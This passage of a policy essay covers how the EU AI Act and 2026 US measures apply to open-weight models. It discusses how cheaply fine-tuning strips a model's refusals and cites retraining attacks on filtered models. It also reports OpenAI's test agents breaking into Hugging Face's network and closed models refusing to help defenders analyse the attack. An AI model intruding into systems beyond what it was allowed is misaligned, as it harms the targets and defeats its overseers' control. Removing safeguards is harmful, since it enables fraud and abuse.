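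Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations in 2026, sells access to it for two years and then publishes the weights. Unless the Commission has accepted that the model poses no systemic risk, the company still has the full set of duties in 2028. The Commission also expects a more thorough risk assessment before key decisions about a model, which surely include publishing its weights.

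Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that they first offered in the EU before the duties began on 2 August 2025. Whether a model qualifies for this extra time seems to depend on when customers first got access to it in any form. OpenAI published gpt-oss a few days after the duties began, so it had no extra time. xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 later that month, but it had been selling the model since 2024. If its customers included people in the EU, xAI appears to have until 2027.

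The Commission doesn't expect developers of these earlier models to retrain them, or make them unlearn material, if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. Developers must disclose and justify such cases in their copyright policies and training summaries.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

A person who fine-tunes a model could become the provider of the new version, but the European Commission treats them as one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

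For many large language models, the number of operations is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters here are the weights. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The table applies the formula to the largest Llama 2 model.

| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 |
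| One-third line | 8.4 × 10^23 ÷ 3 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 6 × 70 billion × 10 million | 4.2 × 10^18 |

The threshold is about 67,000 times the compute used in the fine-tuning. The model is the same size in both calculations, so only the number of tokens matters. Someone would have to train it on about 670 billion tokens to become its provider. At the speed the Commission assumes for an H100, and at $3 an hour, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would cost about $7, while reaching the threshold would cost about $470,000. Real training runs are often less efficient, but the gap would still be very large.

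Training a model on new material can also fall far below the one-third threshold. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with 305 million tokens of biology, and an attacker would need about 600 times as many to become the provider of a new model under this test. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, with a seven-figure budget, could have reached the threshold, since a third of the original processor time would cost about $2.1 million at $3 an hour, but a small actor could not.

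If someone modifying a model cannot find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original, they can instead use a threshold of a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 if the original has systemic risk. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 10 million tokens takes about 8,000 times less computation than the lower threshold.

The Commission deliberately set the computing threshold high so that most people who adapt models would not take on a provider's duties, according to its *General FAQ*. But a hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes may use as much computing as someone who removes its refusals, so the threshold cannot distinguish between them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls this a blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications need very little computing.

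That criticism is right about the people who modify the models, but the original developer may still be responsible. The Commission justifies the one-third test partly by arguing that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive retraining will change a model's systemic risk. Removing refusals is common, takes few resources and is easy to foresee, so by the same reasoning the developer of a model with systemic risk should assess what the model can do without them. No one has to make this assessment for a model below the systemic-risk threshold.

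Because the guidelines' computing test is only indicative, the Commission could also argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, regardless of how much computing that takes. This would surprise people who had relied on the guidelines.

Treating every modifier as a provider would achieve little. For most models, the modifier would only have to document the changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data, none of which would restore the model's refusals. A qualifying open licence would remove the need for the documentation. The duties would be heavier if the original model had systemic risk, because the modified version would then count as having it too.

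### What still applies to small actors

Criminal law applies to anyone who uses a modified model to commit a crime, such as fraud using emails the model wrote. The AI Act doesn't make removing refusals an offence in itself, so the police will usually need evidence of some other crime, and they will have to find the person responsible.

The Act also bans certain practices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added two prohibitions that took effect on 2 December. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. They bar anyone from supplying a system intended to produce such material. They also bar supplying a system for other purposes if it foreseeably produces such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks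 reasonable safeguards. They bar using a system only if the user's purpose is to make the material.

These prohibitions have no computing threshold. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows that an open-source licence doesn't exempt a system from them. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a set of questions and answers, confirms that prohibited practices are illegal whatever a system's release date. The prohibitions therefore cover a person who adapts an old image model to undress people and offers it as a working tool. It is less certain that a file of weights alone counts as an AI "system" before someone adds the software to run it.

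The meaning of "significant technical modification" affects what the original developer must do. If $7 of fine-tuning counts as significant, a developer whose model refuses such requests has probably done enough, even though others can easily remove the refusals. If it doesn't count, the developer may need safeguards that survive fine-tuning, such as keeping sexual images out of the training data. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin organisation that campaigns on the social effects of AI, warned in April that a ban could restrict open-source AI more than intended. The final law partly addresses this concern by requiring developers to correct known misuse only through measures that are reasonable for the way they released the system. The preamble mentions open-source releases as an example.

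The Act's duties for users do not apply to individuals acting for purely personal, non-professional reasons. Making abusive images at home is therefore mainly a matter for criminal law. The new prohibitions also do little about language models that help with scams or weapons.

Product liability may affect businesses more. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive as a source of liability for companies that deploy modified models. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving negligence. A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it can be liable as its manufacturer. Whether a change is substantial depends largely on whether it creates or increases a danger, so even a small amount of fine-tuning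 could count.

If a company removes a model's refusals and sells access to it as a companion chatbot, and the chatbot encourages a customer to self-harm, the customer could sue under the EU's product liability directive. They would have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury. A volunteer who uploads the same model for free is probably exempt, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive also doesn't compensate people for money lost to fraud. Modified models that were on the market before the directive applied fall under the previous law, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

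### Before and after release

The law has the most influence over a model with systemic risk before its developer publishes the weights. The developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and must assess and reduce the risks, but it does not need the Commission's permission to publish. It can show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate, or by another method, though it should then expect more questions. The July amendment removed the Commission's power to give the code general legal force, so the code remains voluntary, but the duties are binding.

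Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model after release. For an open-weight model, which Özcan and colleagues describe as having "no undo button", the provider can only take down its own files and ask other sites to remove their copies. The duty to report serious incidents is also harder to meet, because the provider has to learn of them from other people.

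Fines may still make a developer more careful about its next release, but they are much less of a threat to an anonymous uploader. A recall would also have to be very fast, since a copy of GLM-5.3-Flash with its refusals removed was online within about a week of release.

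## The 2026 American dispute over restricting open-weight models

The EU imposes most of its duties on developers before they release a model. In 2026, American officials argued mainly about users, particularly whether to stop American companies from using open-weight models from China. No ban had followed by early December, though the government had tightened its controls on chips. It had also forced an American company to withdraw two closed models for 19 days in the summer.

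### From Llama 2 to Kimi K3

In July 2024 NTIA, a branch of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them. Its officials worried that rival countries would learn from American releases. Leading laboratories had already followed Llama 2's design and training process to build models about as good, and the officials thought this could weaken American controls on chip exports.

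The Trump administration was even friendlier to open release. In August 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that it opposed export controls on open-weight models. He wrote that a year earlier "policymakers in DC were debating a ban", according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

By 2026 American companies were using Chinese AI models in their products. Airbnb's customer-service agent ran on Alibaba's Qwen, and the coding company Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). In July Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

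On 20 July Axios reported that officials were looking for ways to make Chinese models harder for American companies to use. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists the options as trade restrictions on Chinese laboratories, limits on government purchases and official security warnings. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) points out that an outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce on weights that anyone can download.

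### The companies' letter and Anthropic's reply

Four days later, 25 companies and other organisations urged the government not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia hosts their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on its website. Google and OpenAI signed within three days, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). An article in Lawfare later reported over 230 signatories.

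Many of them had money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors that people need to run downloaded models, Microsoft rents out computers, and Meta and Mistral publish weights. They admitted that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they thought the government should respond by widening access, for example by helping start-ups and researchers get computing power.

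Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. On 27 July Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, but he also worried that people would use capable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. In his view, banning American businesses from using Chinese models would help with neither problem, because a government can train a military model in secret and such attacks are unlikely to come from legitimate American businesses.

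Amodei asked for three other measures: keeping advanced chips out of China, stopping large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The tests would apply to Anthropic too, though a company that already runs such tests would have less to change. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds it hard to understand why an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books would complain about distillation.

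### Where the dispute stood in December

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". This slightly overstated how settled the matter was, because officials kept discussing weaker measures. In November, a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne reported that the administration was considering requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models, though it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had threatened sanctions over distillation in July, but officials had still not restricted or punished the Chinese developers.

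Congress was more alarmed. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report that compared Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment. American carriers had bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

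### Two closed models, withdrawn and restored

The government had already acted quickly against closed models in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, as Khawam explains, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that the government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

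The order was crude, since it cut off American customers whom the government had not meant to restrict. Its legal basis was also uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of whether a company that answers a foreigner's prompt has "exported" anything at all. But the order worked in that nobody outside Anthropic could use the models until the government was satisfied.

Four days after the order, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. The Commerce Department could not have obtained the same result from Z.ai, which is in Beijing. Even if Z.ai had cooperated, it could only have removed its own files. Anthropic settled its dispute by adding safeguards, but Z.ai could not have added them to other people's copies. An American developer of an open-weight model could not have done so either.

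Anthropic complained that the ability that prompted the order was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web notes that the signatories of the July letter made much the same argument, that restricting a capable model takes it away only from people who follow the rules. That argument is stronger for open weights than it was for Anthropic's models, because a criminal could ignore an American ban and run a saved copy of Kimi K3, which was not possible with Mythos 5 in June. GPT-5.5 was also not an equal substitute for every purpose, since it did worse than even the older Mythos Preview in CAISI's tests of exploit-building.

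### Whom each measure reaches

The chokepoints Khawam has in mind for export controls are places where a few companies control something many people need. Once weights are published, they are no longer at a chokepoint, because every copy works as well as the original. The table applies the chokepoint test to the main measures available to the United States, including some that are not export controls.

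| Measure | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on unpublished weights | American companies with closed models | Anyone with a published model |
| Limits on chips and rented computing | Chinese developers of future models | People running existing models |
| Duties on companies that host models | Customers who rent in the United States | Foreign hosts and people with their own machines |
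| Bans on business use | Law-abiding American companies | Criminals and users abroad |
| Public funding of safer models | Developers who want the money, and users willing to switch | Attackers who prefer another model |

### Unpublished weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the requirement did not cover open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model.

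The exemption resembled DeepSeek's tiers. Each time a company anywhere published a stronger model, the American government would have stopped controlling some closed ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the control on weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The June order to Anthropic was instead a letter to one company about particular models.

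It is unclear whether the government could use export law to stop an American company from publishing an old model. An article in Just Security warns that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded the weights, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. Restrictions could also be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Mark and Scher (2025) think the amendment probably doesn't cover weights, but they still describe restrictions on releasing them as a "prior restraint", meaning that officials block publication in advance, which American courts rarely allow. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and would build protections for speech into any licensing system. Even if the courts upheld the restrictions, they would bind American companies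 such as Meta and OpenAI but not the Chinese company Moonshot.

### Chips and rented computers

Chips are a much better chokepoint, because developers need thousands of them to train a leading model and Nvidia designs many of the best. Chinese developers had got around earlier controls by renting American chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires sellers to get a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

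The department set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". To find a chip's score, multiply its speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 handles 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. With that many, a Chinese company could match the 2.1 million processor-hours that OpenAI spent on the larger gpt-oss model in just under four months. Training something the size of Kimi K3 would take far longer. The small actor who rents 18 processors to run Kimi K3 is at about 2 per cent of the threshold, and the rule doesn't apply to American customers anyway.

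Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that if the United States strictly enforced its controls, including those against smuggling, it would have 12 times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese companies could use, instead of six times. By 2030 the ratio could be from five to 17, depending on how quickly China learns to make its own chips. Under a more lenient policy, it would be three or five.

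Anthropic favours the strict version. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that tighter controls would push China to become self-sufficient rather than stay dependent on American technology. Nvidia would also lose sales. Huang lost his job for 11 days in November during a scandal over an executive at Megaspeed, a customer that American officials were investigating for supplying Chinese companies. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that on his return he told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. It puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips that reached China at $10 billion.

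If the controls work, they could lengthen the lag and give defenders more time to prepare. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* suggests the developers are worried. But a chip shortage affects the next model, and people can keep running the models Moonshot and Z.ai have already published.

Limiting distillation would work in a similar way, because the owner of a closed model can refuse to serve a suspicious customer. The House committees say that major Chinese developers used false accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models. Zhou (2026) says in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic made this harder in October, partly by preventing users from editing a conversation's history. The signatories of the July letter accept action against unlawful copying but defend distillation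 itself as a normal technique. A law that did not distinguish the two would also hurt American start-ups.

### Companies that host models

Few people own enough processors to run the largest open-weight models, so most users depend on a company that does. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but favours action through the companies that provide access. An article in Tech Policy Press agrees with the July letter that a ban would be a terrible idea, but says the industry's campaign "overshot its mark". Rejecting a ban does not require exempting open-weight models from all duties to reduce foreseeable risks.

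Congress could require companies that specialise in hosting models to filter requests and close the accounts of people who misuse a model. This would restore some of the service-side safeguards that are lost when a model is downloaded. A company that rents out general-purpose computers may not know which model a customer is running, and finding out would mean inspecting private work. Requiring that kind of company to check customers' identities and keep records would be more realistic.

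Some proposals would instead make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If the aim is to prevent misuse, a model's country of origin is the wrong basis for liability. An American company would be liable for hosting Qwen with good filters, but not for hosting a version of gpt-oss with its refusals removed.

Duties on hosts affect people who need rented machines, so they are most effective for the largest models. An attacker can avoid them by renting abroad or by choosing a smaller model, such as the version of GLM-5.3-Flash with its safeguards removed. Either choice would leave the attacker with less capability or convenience, which is a modest but real benefit to everyone else.

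### Bans on business use

The US could discourage use of Chinese models by putting their developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but this may not stop Americans from downloading the models. The list mainly restricts what others may supply to a company, and a free download supplies nothing to the developer. Z.ai is already on the list, according to the House committees, which call it by its older name, Zhipu, yet Americans could still download GLM-5.3. ChinaTechNews' July article nonetheless describes listing as effectively blocking American access to the developers' technology without a licence.

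A direct ban would be broader but hard to apply. A company can download a model, retrain it, rename it and build it into a product without mentioning where it came from. Thomson Reuters told its news agency, Reuters, that it had "substantially retrained" Qwen for its own use, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the result was still Chinese. Even the government lost track of which models it was using. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

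The House committees worry that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that companies will come to depend on suppliers who answer to Beijing. These concerns are a better reason for restricting business use than preventing crime. Airbnb replied that it used few Chinese models and ran them only through approved American providers. That protects its customers' data from the Chinese developer but doesn't rule out a fault trained into the weights, which is why John Moolenaar, one of the committee chairmen, said that risks remain even when companies run the models themselves.

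That might justify a ban for a power grid, but public disclosure seems more proportionate for a tool that estimates food delivery times. Neither measure would affect someone using a model with its safeguards removed to commit fraud.

### Paying for a safer alternative

The House committees also want to "build the American alternative", and Hedlin proposes that the government fund one by promising tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet published criteria for performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Hedlin would also have federal agencies favour secure American open-weight models, and have developers of closed models sell open-model developers the right to distil their best models.

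The payment would reward developers for meeting release conditions, an incentive American law lacks. The government could require, for instance, that a model still lack dangerous biological knowledge after outsiders had tried to retrain it. Developers who ignored the criteria could still publish their models but would not receive the payment. Hedlin adds that the United States could share its safety methods with China, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

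The plan would most help hospitals and businesses that now choose Chinese models on price. An attacker would keep using GLM-5.3 or any other model with the necessary abilities. Officials might also care more about beating China on performance than about safety. A subsidised American model could then become the most dangerous one available for download, which would make later releases look harmless by comparison.

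### Concentration of power

The signatories of the July letter warn that a world with only a few closed models would have weaker competition and "single points of failure". Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Anthropic's customers had some experience of this problem in June, when they lost two models because of one government letter.

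Publishing a model's weights lets many more people use it but does much less to spread the ability to build one. Training still takes huge numbers of processors, mostly from Nvidia, which has also agreed to buy Hugging Face. A business can avoid depending on a single supplier without using a model that can build exploits. Amodei accepts that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, but wants the most capable models tested.

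So concentration is a good argument against banning all open-weight models, but a weaker one for publishing any particular dangerous model. The decision is hard when the same skill, such as finding mistakes in code, makes a model both useful and dangerous.

Truth on the Market also answers the opposite worry, that open weights would themselves concentrate power. Dean Ball of OpenAI argued that free models discourage investment in better ones, and that if free models dominated, the state would end up providing AI. OpenAI earns its money from closed models and would gain if people believed this. Companies in both countries were still investing heavily in 2026, so his argument remains a prediction.

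### Foreign supply

If American companies stopped publishing weights, other countries would probably turn to Chinese models. According to another article in Just Security, most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a leading model, and many can't afford to rely entirely on closed ones. Many users have already switched. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla.

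The argument that Chinese companies will publish equivalent models anyway justifies American releases only up to the level of the best Chinese ones, even if that prediction is right. If Anthropic had published Mythos 5 in July, no Chinese company would have been offering an equivalent. Four months later, in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well in AISI's tests, and publishing Mythos 5 then would have added much less.

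Chinese companies may not always release their models' weights, either. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that when President Xi Jinping endorsed openness in July, he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with security and control. In October the government announced draft export controls that CNAS, a Washington think tank, saw as a possible move away from open weights.

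If Beijing restricted releases, the strongest reason for American companies to keep publishing would weaken, and a joint standard would be more plausible. Amodei says that mandatory tests would work only if they were global, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it would be at risk too.

### Defenders' need for access

The signatories also argue that people who protect computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. Their best evidence is the break-in at Hugging Face in July, when closed models refused to analyse the attack and the company's security team turned to GLM-5.2. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own AI agents, which also ran on closed models. Mishcon de Reya reports that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability internally, and treats the incident as evidence against relying on closed systems.

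A provider could fix the second failure by verifying security teams and relaxing its filters for them. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations. But a provider has to identify the defenders before the emergency, and it can easily miss small companies.

Amodei doubts that wide access generally helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where he thinks attackers would have the advantage even if everyone had the same model. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

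Hacking is less one-sided, since a defender can use a model to find a flaw and fix it, though the fix still has to reach every machine in time. The House committees point to South Korea, where someone broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is some of the most direct evidence of harm so far, but DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service, so the attacker may not have needed to download one.

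Defenders have a strong case for access to a capable open-weight model once attackers have one, but a much weaker case for the release that first gives attackers access.

### The weakness that closed models share

Opponents of restriction sometimes argue that open weights are not the real problem, because fine-tuning can also remove a closed model's refusals. The July letter argues more broadly that closed models can be stolen or misused, or "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's network that month.

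Closed models share the weakness, but their providers have remedies that open developers lack. In June Anthropic was able to switch off both of its models, agree on new safeguards and apply them to every user in under three weeks.

Those remedies help only if the provider notices a problem and chooses to act, and outsiders have little way of checking whether it does. That is a reason to test closed models as well, which Amodei supports, but it doesn't justify exempting open ones. The two kinds need different tests. Testers can reasonably leave a closed model's filters and monitoring in place, because these will also apply to its users. With an open-weight model, testers would first have to remove its refusals and retrain it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because somebody will do the same within days of its release.
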